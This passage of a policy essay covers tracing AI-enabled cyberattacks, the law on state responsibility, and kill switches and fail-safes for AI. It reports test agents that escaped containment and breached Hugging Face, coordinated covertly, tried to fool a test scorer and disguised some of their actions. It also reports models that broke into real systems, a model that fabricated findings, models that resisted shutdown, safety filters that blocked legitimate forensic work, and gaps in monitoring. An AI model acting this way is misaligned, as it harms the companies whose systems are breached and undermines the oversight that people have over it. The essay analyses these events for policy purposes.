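A second difference is that models can be copied. Tracing plutonium to a reactor points to the small number of people who could have taken it, but a model may have millions of identical copies, so identifying the model may not narrow down the suspects. A developer that gives weights to a few partners could make different tiny changes to each copy, which would show whose copy leaked if the developer recovered the file. This wouldn't help with anonymous public downloads, and the thief might remove the marks by fine-tuning.

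Nuclear forensics also has limits. Laboratories need samples or records from known plants for comparison, and governments guard these closely. Even a perfect match would show only which country made the material, not whether its government supplied it or a thief took it. Similarly, tracing an attack to GLM-5.2 would not prove that its Chinese developer was responsible.

### How investigators linked the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI

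Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous AI system had carried out from beginning to end. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement. It knew which of its machines the intruder had reached and which passwords it had taken, but not who was behind the attack or which model they had used. It did not know whether the model was a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one that had none.

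The company's staff first tried to analyse the logs with hosted models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The providers' safety filters blocked much of the work because analysts had to submit the attacker's real commands and malicious code, and the filters could not distinguish the analysts from someone planning an attack. The staff then switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own computers. They reconstructed the events in hours instead of the usual days, without sending the attack data or the stolen passwords outside the company.

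Hugging Face got much of its evidence from outside its own network. While stopping the attack, it recovered some of the agents' logs from a machine that belonged to another company's customer and that the agents had taken over as a base. GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of the commands the agents had encrypted. Hugging Face still could not identify the model behind the agents or its operator from this detailed record.

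OpenAI did not know that it was involved when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual requests inside its research network, and staff traced them to a hacking test called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report, nothing yet connected this activity with Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* reports that sources told Reuters the company did not notice the hacking spree until after the FBI had heard about the breach.

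OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the attack by comparing their findings. OpenAI found that the agents had been storing files in someone's account on an outside service, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the files. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of these credentials after discovering their theft. Hugging Face reported that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an internal OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its responsibility the next day.

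Any one of these matches could have misled investigators. The agents also used credentials that other people had accidentally published, which a different thief could have found too. Someone trying to frame OpenAI could have planted the server name. But an unrelated attacker would be very unlikely to share the stolen credentials, the storage account and the server name, and OpenAI also had its own logs of the agents' actions. OpenAI's admission strengthens the attribution because the company had strong reason to look for another explanation.

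Hugging Face's work with GLM-5.2 may well have been essential, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* suggests. OpenAI's alert on 19 July went off independently, but OpenAI might not have connected it with the intrusion if Hugging Face had not known which credentials the intruder took. If OpenAI had deleted its logs or kept quiet, Hugging Face would have had only a server name and a strong suspicion.

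### What the victim could not see

Hugging Face's timeline refers to a single agent trying to steal the answers to a test. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study the risks of advanced AI, later had access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 700 agents had taken part. They had coordinated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

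Wijk and colleagues also disagreed with Hugging Face about the motive. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI's report, published the same day, still described an attempt to find or steal solutions. The two aims are closely related, and some agents may have had both. But the disagreement shows how uncertain inferences about intent can be, even with far more evidence than most victims will get.

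The victim's records provided some evidence on this point. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it used a setting that only simulates the result. That is hard to reconcile with sabotage, though a careful spy might do the same.

The independent review also has weaknesses. OpenAI set the review's scope, excluding earlier incidents during training and the company's own investigation, and could redact information that was not public. Wijk and colleagues said that, except where they noted it, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their own actions, though only on a small scale.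 The review's findings on the agents' behaviour are still the best available, but the reviewers could not independently establish how OpenAI had handled its earlier warnings.

### Other intrusions by models under test

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic also disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. According to the company's report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no evidence that the models tried to hide what they did, but judged that they had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

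Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed similar behaviour, and The Indian Express reported three victims in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

The public knows about these cases because the developers disclosed or confirmed them. If a developer missed an intrusion or chose not to report it, the victim might have recorded it as the work of an unknown criminal. The number of disclosed cases is therefore a minimum, and a company that reports many of them may simply be better at detecting them.

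The cases also differ on intent. The Claude models were told in their instructions that their targets were not real. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, and went ahead anyway. This difference matters to a developer trying to correct the behaviour, but much less to the companies whose systems the models entered.

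### Responsibility when nobody gave the order

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier, a veteran writer on computer security, asked why the United States was not prosecuting OpenAI anyway under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that escaped its creator's control and disabled thousands of computers.

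Robert Morris, the student who wrote the worm, did not mean to cause damage. But a court convicted him, and an appeals court upheld the verdict because he had intended his program to enter other people's computers without permission. No public evidence suggests that OpenAI's staff intended that. They wanted the models to attack software inside a closed test. The comparison therefore supports holding careless experimenters responsible more strongly than it supports convicting OpenAI under this law.

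OpenAI could have been careless without ordering the attack, if it failed to take reasonable precautions given what it knew. On 27 June, three weeks before it discovered the attack, staff investigating an alert found agents in the same kind of test using an internal server to exchange messages and explore the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the relevant flaws. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

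The risk of another escape was foreseeable, because OpenAI was deliberately testing hacking skills with some safeguards off and agents had just taken over one of its servers. In OpenAI's defence, the exact route was hard to predict, since its staff had responded to the known problem and the agents then used a flaw that nobody had known about. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for dealing with incidents did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

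Others contributed too. Some people left their passwords exposed, Hugging Face and the maker of the server software had flaws in their products, and the test included tasks that may have been impossible to solve honestly. But none of them could have stopped the test. OpenAI chose the models, the safeguards and the conditions, and could have paused the work at any point, so it should bear most of the responsibility. A rule that excused a developer because no employee ordered the attack would reward companies for supervising their agents less.

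Heavy penalties could encourage companies to hide such incidents. Wijk and colleagues knew that a critical report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators, and said this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though not their conclusions. A sensible compromise would reduce fines for companies that report promptly but still require them to pay for the harm they caused.

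The problem is more serious between states. Schneier predicts that there would have been an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had attacked Hugging Face. An innocent company might truthfully call such an attack a testing accident, but an intelligence service that had ordered it could make the same claim. The test instructions and the agents' reasoning could help distinguish an accident from a deliberate attack, but the accused would hold that evidence.

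### What would make attribution easier?

One proposal is to give AI agents identifiers. An agent would present each service it contacted with a digitally signed certificate naming the company responsible for the agent. The service could check the signature and know whom to call if something went wrong. The certificate needn't name the individual customer, because the provider could keep that name private unless a court asked for it.

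Criminals would leave out the certificates or steal somebody else's, and agents that escape from a test might do the same. In July the agents used other people's passwords and attacked from an outside machine, so a certificate issued by OpenAI would probably not have reached Hugging Face. Identifiers would be more useful if services gave unidentified agents less access, but that would penalise people who value anonymity or run their own open-weight models.

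Identifiers are easier to justify inside a laboratory, because giving each agent its own credential takes little effort and affects nobody outside the company. Many of OpenAI's test agents had shared a password for the internal server, which made their actions harder to tell apart. OpenAI removed the shared password from new research jobs in early July.

Logs are more valuable than identifiers because investigators can use them to find out what an agent did even if it concealed its identity. A company has to keep them for long enough and in a place where the agents can't alter them. OpenAI's investigators traced the message board's origins to 8 May, 72 days before the alert that led them to the Hugging Face attack. They could not have done this if the company had deleted its logs after 30 days.

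Keeping every customer's conversations that long would intrude considerably on privacy, and the stored records would attract thieves. Keeping records longer only for the riskiest uses, such as hacking tests and agents with access to outside systems, would provide many of the benefits. Ordinary conversations could be deleted sooner. These rules would not affect someone running a private copy of an open-weight model.

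A duty to report would help only if it applied early enough. OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face a day after learning of it, so a reporting deadline that started once harm to an outsider was confirmed would have changed little. A duty to report serious containment failures could have required OpenAI to notify a regulator on 5 July, when it found that agents had taken over the server. The regulator might then have asked whether it was safe to resume. If the duty also covered minor failures, companies would send so many reports that officials might miss the important ones.

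METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the company's own investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that the researchers would examine the "motives" behind an agent's behaviour and how its training produced them. A victim can't answer those questions. The researchers would be more credible if a regulator, rather than the company, set the scope of their work.

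The easiest improvement may be a standing channel between victims and AI providers. A victim could send every major provider the addresses, server names and storage accounts that appeared in an attack, along with cryptographic fingerprints of stolen passwords and keys. If those credentials were long and random, a provider could use the fingerprints to check for a match without learning the credentials themselves. The providers could then search their logs immediately. In July, two companies that happened to be in contact made the connection within hours of OpenAI's question about the credentials. A smaller victim might not have known whom to ask, or might not have received an answer.

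Such a channel could be misused to spy on customers or competitors, so providers should confirm a match only to a verified investigator. The same verification could also unblock forensic work. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions after the attack, but a company needs that approval before an emergency. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines. This is good advice even for defenders with special access, because the attack may turn out to have come from the provider's own model.

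## How should accusations of AI-enabled attacks be judged?

Investigators who think they have traced an attack still have to convince people who haven't seen their evidence. OpenAI's admission largely settled who was behind the Hugging Face intrusion, but governments accused of spying rarely admit it. Other governments then have to decide whether to believe the accusation and how to respond, often while the best evidence stays secret.

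### From technical finding to political accusation

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. Technical analysts establish how the attacker got in. Operational analysts combine those findings with other information to work out what kind of attacker it was and what it wanted. Senior officials then judge who was responsible, why, and how to respond. Uncertainty tends to grow from one level to the next, because log files can show which flaw an attacker used but rarely reveal a motive.

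Evidence from outside the computers involved becomes more important as the questions become more political. In 1998, American investigators discovered that someone had been stealing data from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities. Military intelligence staff combined the digital traces with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspected buildings, and eventually attributed the theft to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. A private company could not have collected most of this evidence.

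Investigators can also make mistakes at the higher levels. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume that Iran gave the orders, because that is what they expect. To guard against this, they suggest having a separate team repeat the analysis in serious cases. They also want officials to state how probable a conclusion is, since "probably" can easily become "certainly" as a report moves up to a minister.

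An accuser must decide how much evidence to publish. When the United States blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures in 2014, the FBI's only public evidence at first was a press release describing similarities to earlier attacks. As Eichensehr (2020) recounts in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, some governments accepted this, but several security specialists did not, and one company blamed a Sony insider. In response, the FBI revealed that the hackers had carelessly exposed internet addresses used only by North Korea.

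An accusation can also have legal and financial effects. After the United States and its allies blamed the Russian military for the NotPetya cyberattack, insurers cited war exclusions when refusing claims from companies that had lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### When an attack counts as a state's

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Courts and governments treat many of them as binding custom, although they are not a treaty. A state commits a wrongful act if conduct that legally counts as its own breaks one of its international obligations.

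A state is responsible for what its officials and soldiers do, even when they exceed their orders. It is harder to hold a state responsible for private hackers. Under Article 8 of the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), their conduct counts as the state's if they act on its instructions or under its "direction or control". The International Court of Justice interprets control narrowly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and armed rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not hold the United States responsible for everything the rebels did, because the evidence did not show that the United States controlled the particular operations in question. Proof that a ministry pays a group of hackers may therefore not be enough to make the state responsible for their attacks.

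The Commission wrote these rules before AI agents existed. On the simplest reading, an agent is a tool of whoever runs it. If an army unit uses one to attack a foreign network, the attack would probably count as the state's even if the agent chose some of the targets. If a private company's agent escapes from a test, as OpenAI's did, the company's home country isn't responsible merely because the company is based there.

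That country still has duties. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate other states' rights. Experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, applied the idea to computer attacks in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). They also recommended that governments respond to reasonable requests to stop attacks from their territory on another country's critical infrastructure. Both recommendations are voluntary norms.

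This duty is useful when nobody can tell who ordered an attack. A victim that has traced an agent to a data centre abroad can ask the government there to act, without accusing it of anything. Even if the government didn't know about the agent before, it can't claim ignorance after the request.

If a state has committed a wrongful act, the victim can demand that it stop and repair the damage. The victim can also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, such as disrupting the attacker's servers. Countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must aim to make the other state comply. The victim should normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, though it can take urgent steps to protect itself. A state that retaliates against the wrong country breaks the law itself. A victim has the right to use force in self-defence only if the act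 was an armed attack.

Expelling diplomats or refusing to trade is usually lawful, so a government can do either without proving its accusation. These responses matter for espionage. International law has no general ban on peacetime spying, so even proof that a state ran a spying campaign may not give the victim a right to countermeasures.

### How much proof does an accuser owe?

The International Law Commission deliberately left questions of proof out of its articles on state responsibility. The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges, such as genocide, but has not specified what lower standard applies to less serious wrongs. According to Eichensehr, the United States says a state attributing an attack must act reasonably under the circumstances, and Britain says the state must be confident in its attribution before it responds.

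UN experts agreed in 2015 that accusations against states should be substantiated, and that tracing an attack to a country's territory or equipment may not be enough to blame its government. A later group of 25 experts repeated both points in a 2021 UN report. Neither group specified how much evidence an accuser should give or who should see it. Every UN member endorsed the 2015 norms in 2021, but CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* notes that agreement on norms has not been enough by itself.

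The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands deny that international law obliges them to publish evidence for their accusations. They often publish some anyway, but call it a policy choice. Eichensehr thinks this wording is meant to stop a legal duty from developing, because a practice becomes customary law only if states follow it consistently and believe that the law requires it.

She accepts that no such duty exists for attacks too small to count as armed attacks, but argues for creating one. An accusing state would have to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check its claim. Otherwise, she warns, a government could falsely blame a rival for a power cut, then cite the invented attack as a precedent for its own attacks on power grids.

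Governments object that publishing details can expose their sources. Rid and Buchanan take this seriously but think officials are often too cautious. They argue that details make an accusation more credible, let outsiders improve the analysis and help other potential victims defend themselves. Eichensehr adds that private companies have published detailed attributions without secret intelligence. Details also help readers find mistakes, such as the impossible dates in the American agencies' advisory on distillation.

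### Anthropic's accusation against a Chinese group

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, of using Claude to spy on roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) listed technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and notified the authorities.

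The attackers chose the targets and built software that split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then looked for flaws, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

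Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, and cited the pace, which reached several operations per second, as evidence of automation. But Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

The 13-page report gave no evidence that the group was Chinese or worked for a government. It also contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has targeted them.

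Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets fitted the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he couldn't disclose, and that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research laboratories.

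Critics wanted more technical detail in the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said it contained nothing that defenders could act on. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, welcomed the disclosure but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. The Stack, a technology news site, contrasted the report with one that the security company Volexity had published a month earlier, which described a China-linked group using language models and did include indicators.

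Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic did have a commercial interest in how people saw the threat. That interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's own accusation was false.

Later evidence has weakened some of the criticism. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quoted a specialist who refused to believe that attackers could get so much out of models that frustrated everyone else. The Hugging Face intrusion has since shown that agents can carry out a long attack without anyone directing it, but it doesn't show who was behind GTG-1002.

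China denied involvement. Finnemore and Hollis (2020), in *Beyond Naming and Shaming*, found that accused states uniformly deny such charges or decline to comment. Since a government would probably deny the accusation whether or not it was guilty, China's denial is weak evidence of its innocence.

### Why a provider may have proof that outsiders can't check

Providers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. The records of an attack may include data stolen from victims, and publishing how the provider identified the attackers would help them hide next time. Governments or security companies may also have supplied part of the evidence in confidence.

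A victim of ordinary malicious software can send a copy of it to several laboratories and compare their conclusions. The attackers' conversations with Claude were stored on Anthropic's computers, and possibly the attackers' own, so an outside laboratory could not have obtained them independently.

A provider could let independent reviewers read its records under a confidentiality agreement and publish their conclusions, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face intrusion. Reviewers from several countries would be more convincing in a dispute between states. The provider could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its records when it makes the accusation. If it released the records years later, anyone could check that they hadn't changed since the accusation, but not that they were accurate.

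An accusation would also be easier to judge if the accuser gave a separate level of confidence for each part. Anthropic was in an excellent position to know that someone had misused Claude, and a fairly good one to know that the same group was behind several intrusions. Its claim that the group worked for the Chinese state needed evidence from elsewhere. The overlap with earlier Chinese operations may be strong evidence, but Klein's description of it is too brief to tell.

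### How a false flag weakens evidence

Rid and Buchanan warn that attackers can easily fake clues such as working hours and language. Under Bayes' rule, the more likely an impostor would be to leave the same clues, the less those clues support an accusation.

Suppose investigators initially think there is a 50% chance that suspect A carried out an attack and a 50% chance that an impostor did. They then find clues that A would leave 90% of the time. Their new belief in A's guilt should be *ap* / (*ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*), where *a* is their initial belief (0.5), *p* is the chance of seeing the clues if A did it (0.9), and *q* is the chance of seeing them if an impostor did.

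If an impostor would leave the same clues 30% of the time, the result is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. If an impostor would leave them only 5% of the time, it is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%. The same clues are much more convincing when they are hard to fake.

People who start with different opinions can also reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

| Starting belief in A's guilt | If an impostor leaves the clues 30% of the time | If an impostor leaves them 5% of the time |
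|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 82% |
| 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 80% | 92% | 99% |

Clues that are easy to fake may convince an ally that already suspects country A, while a neutral country still thinks A is probably innocent. Clues that are hard to fake bring their views much closer together.

Adding more clues helps only if an impostor would struggle to fake them all. Three independent clues, each with the 90% and 30% chances used above, would raise belief from 50% to 96%. But someone pretending to be a Chinese official would probably keep Chinese office hours, take weekends off and observe the holidays too. If those clues always appear together, the second and third add no information, and belief rises only to 75%.

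The choice of Claude is also ambiguous evidence. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for Chinese state hackers to use an American model whose provider would probably notice them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. An impostor trying to frame China would also have wanted to be noticed. Suppose Chinese state hackers would have chosen Claude 20% of the time and an impostor 40%. Learning that the attackers used Claude would then lower the probability of China's guilt from 75% to 60%.

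A simpler explanation is that the attackers used Claude because it was good at the job. Chinese companies have worked hard to buy access to it through resellers, and the attackers' efforts to disguise their requests suggest that they didn't want to be caught. No public evidence points to a false flag in this case.

Attackers do sometimes plant evidence to implicate someone else, though. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and part of one file matched a program used by North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that this part listed programming tools that differed from those used to build the rest of the file, so someone had copied it in. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Kaspersky could detect the forgery because it had a copy of the software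 to examine, whereas outsiders had none in the GTG-1002 case.

### Who could settle a disputed accusation?

Investigators of chemical attacks have faced similar disputes, and their institutions are the usual models for a body that would judge cyberattacks.

| Institution | Who investigates | What it can decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation team of the chemical weapons organisation (OPCW) | The organisation's own staff | Who used chemical weapons in certain attacks in Syria | An accused state can refuse to cooperate |
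| UN Secretary-General's mechanism | Experts and laboratories nominated by governments | Whether someone used chemical or biological weapons | It has not been a standing means of naming culprits |
| RAND's proposed consortium (2017) | Experts from companies, universities and research groups | Who carried out a major cyberattack | It would have no power to demand evidence |

Under the Secretary-General's mechanism, any UN member can report a suspected attack and ask for an investigation. When rockets hit the Damascus suburb of Ghouta in August 2013, a UN team was already in the city. Within four weeks, the team reported clear evidence of the nerve agent sarin, but its mandate did not allow it to say who had fired the rockets.

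A later joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW could name those responsible, until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The next year, the OPCW's members voted to create their own team, over the objections of Russia and others. In April 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. Members suspended Syria's voting rights a year later. The process was slow, but no single country could veto its public finding.

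RAND's 2017 proposal would keep governments out of the investigation. A global consortium of technical and policy experts would investigate major cyberattacks at the victims' request and publish its findings and methods. RAND argued that a standing body would be better at tracking attackers over time than investigators assembled for a single case. But without a treaty, the consortium would depend on voluntary cooperation, and the companies supplying experts could have commercial interests in the outcome.

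The chemical investigations suggest that a cyber body should establish what happened separately from who did it. For example, it might confirm that an AI agent had broken into a hospital, and identify the model, before anyone blamed a state. Those findings would often be easier to agree on than who was responsible, and the victim could show them to a government whose territory the attacker had used.

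Evidence is a bigger problem. Chemical investigators can send samples to several laboratories, and in Syria they could compare sarin from an attack with material from the government's declared stockpile. A body investigating a hosted model would need the provider's logs, so governments would have to require providers to keep them and let the body examine them. Those requirements wouldn't help if the attacker ran an open-weight model privately, because no provider would have logs of its use.

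States have reasons to resist an international body that judges such accusations. Those with the best intelligence agencies would have to share their sources or accept a weaker conclusion reached without that evidence. Many states also carry out cyber operations themselves and don't want investigators looking into them. Governments also use accusations as a political tool, and may want to choose when to accuse a rival or to stay silent in return for a concession.

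Countries that are often accused may fear that Western experts and companies would dominate the body. But they also make accusations. Rupp's *Striking the Right Balance* lists Russia and China among the countries that publicly attribute cyber operations, and in 2020 a Chinese security company accused the CIA of an 11-year hacking campaign. Any of these governments could therefore benefit from a rule requiring its accusers to show evidence.

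Eichensehr wants an international body to supplement rather than replace the present mix of governments, companies and researchers, because different accusers convince different audiences. A Chinese company might help investigate Russia but not its own government, and the opposite might be true of an American one. Several independent findings are also harder to dismiss than one, if each group has examined the evidence itself. In 2020 the Czech foreign ministry supported its allies' accusation against Russia but admitted that it had not seen the primary forensic evidence, so its support showed solidarity without adding evidence.

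An international body would also become a target for hacking. In April 2018, Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence agents near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its network. A body holding AI companies' private logs would be at least as tempting a target and need strong security from the start.

### Striking back too soon, or never answering

How sure a government should be depends on what it plans to do. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, acting against the real culprit would do *B* units of good and acting against an innocent country would do *C* units of harm. If *P* is the probability that the suspect is guilty, acting makes sense when *P* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*).

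If responding to the wrong country would do as much harm as a correct response would do good, a government needs to be more than 50% sure who carried out the attack before it responds. If the harm would be nine times as large as the good, it needs to be more than 90% sure, and if it would be 99 times as large, it needs to be more than 99% sure. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the rule shows why evidence that justifies a private warning may not justify disabling another country's servers. A government that retaliated whenever it was exactly 95% sure would hit an innocent country about once in every 20 cases.

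Political pressure can make governments act before they are sure enough who was responsible. Rid and Buchanan warn that events may outpace investigators, and that less time makes attribution less reliable. Anthropic needed ten days to map the GTG-1002 campaign even though it had the logs. The Dutch waited almost six months before publicly accusing the four Russians they had caught near the OPCW. They used the time to coordinate with other countries, and the delay didn't weaken their case.

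Governments can ask the suspected state for an explanation in the meantime. The channel for AI incidents that China and the United States agreed to set up in September 2026 could help, especially if an attack might be a testing accident. Asking privately does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, but it gives a guilty government time to destroy evidence, so investigators should first preserve the logs they can reach.

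Waiting for certainty can become an excuse for never responding. In *Cyber legalism*, Kello (2021) argues that Western countries have a serious problem punishing cyberattacks, because their leaders repeatedly warn about them and the attacks continue. Rid and Buchanan feared that countries would stop worrying about getting caught if being caught had no consequences.

Publishing evidence can disrupt an attacker even if no punishment follows. After the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese military hacking unit in 2013, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal for almost 160. The operators of another campaign shut it down within an hour of Kaspersky's report on it. The disruption doesn't always last. The group behind a third campaign moved its servers to Hong Kong and carried on.

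Many useful responses don't require naming a state. Anthropic could ban the accounts behind GTG-1002 and warn the victims whether or not China was responsible. Companies can also fix the flaws an attacker used, and governments can ask a foreign data centre to disconnect the attacker. These steps should begin immediately, while investigators are still working out whom to accuse.

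## Can a technical fail-safe for AI be built?

A company or government can often stop a harmful AI system before anyone knows who is responsible for it. A kill switch depends on someone noticing the problem and ordering a shutdown, whereas a fail-safe stops the system automatically when permission lapses. An old example is the dead man's handle on trains, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go.

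Either mechanism has to stop the right system, in time, everywhere it runs. It also has to withstand attempts to disable it, and it mustn't go off by mistake. Some of these aims conflict, since a mechanism that stops a system at the first sign of trouble leaves no time to check for a false alarm. In laboratory tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the mechanism shouldn't depend on the system's cooperation.

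A fail-safe is most useful when people hesitate to shut an AI system down. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Michael Vermeer of RAND, who thinks companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where one is easy to build, because a shutdown disrupts their business and helps their competitors. A fail-safe stops the system unless someone renews its permission to run. The drawback is that the system also stops if that person falls ill or a server crashes.

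### Six places to stop an AI system

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's technology policy centre CSET, sorts possible stops by the level of technology at which they act. Each level has an owner, not necessarily the model's developer, who can carry out the stop. The table applies this approach to six levels. Its speeds are rough estimates that assume somebody has already identified the system.

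| Level | Who controls it | Speed | What else it stops | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and interface | Model's provider | Seconds to minutes | Other work on the same account | Other accounts, and copies outside the provider's control |
| Model and agent software | Developer, or company running the agent | Seconds to minutes | Every user, if the whole model goes down | Copies elsewhere, and passwords the agent has stolen |
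| Chip | Chip's owner, or whoever issues its licences | Minutes by hand, up to the full licence period otherwise | Every job on the chip | Chips without a licence mechanism, unless the owner helps |
| Data centre | Its operator | Minutes to hours | Other customers' work | Copies in other data centres |
| Power | Electricity company or grid operator | Hours to days, because of backup power | Neighbouring users, and possibly the wider grid | Sites with their own generators, or in other countries |
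| Network | Internet providers and exchanges | Minutes for one address, much longer for every path | Ordinary traffic | A copy that can keep working offline |

Feldgoise and colleagues recommend looking for the least disruptive action that will end the incident. To do this, officials need to know where the problem is coming from, who owns the relevant switch and how to contact them. Someone then has to check that the action worked.

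A provider that knows too little about its customers may have to cut off everyone. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality on that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide.

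A company that runs its own agents can stop them one at a time or all together. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, has developed an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that the switch blocks the credentials an agent needs. This should work for credentials the company issued, but not for ones the agent stole from someone else.

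The slowest part of stopping an AI is often the human decision to do so. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI told its staff to pause suspicious activity unless they can identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes. This rule works partly like a fail-safe, because staff must pause the activity if they are still unsure. But the agents in July averaged one action every 22 seconds, so at that rate they could take about 80 more actions before being paused.

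Detection is a bigger weakness. Anthropic ran its automatic monitoring ten times on each of 40 attacks simulated for the test. Axios reports that the monitoring missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is encouraging, but it is easier to design a monitor for an incident that has already happened.

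Broad shutdowns cause more damage as people rely more on AI. In RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot warns that cutting off computing power would also halt the lawful work of businesses and institutions. Shutting a system off can also be unsafe. A hospital that uses AI to plan shifts can go back to paper, but one that uses it to monitor patients needs a simpler program or extra nurses ready to take over.

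### Cutting the power

No program can run without electricity, so cutting the power is a possible fail-safe. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) puts it last on a ladder of six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly. The paper concludes that American authorities can't count on doing it quickly, partly because it is unclear who may lawfully order it.

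Data centres are built to keep running through a power cut, so cutting off the grid supply may not stop an AI system. In the summer of 2025, a fire knocked out an electrical substation in Loudoun County, Virginia. The data centres it served ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*. To stop a system there, officials would also have had to disable the generators and batteries. They would have needed a way into the building or the help of the operator, who could instead switch off the right servers.

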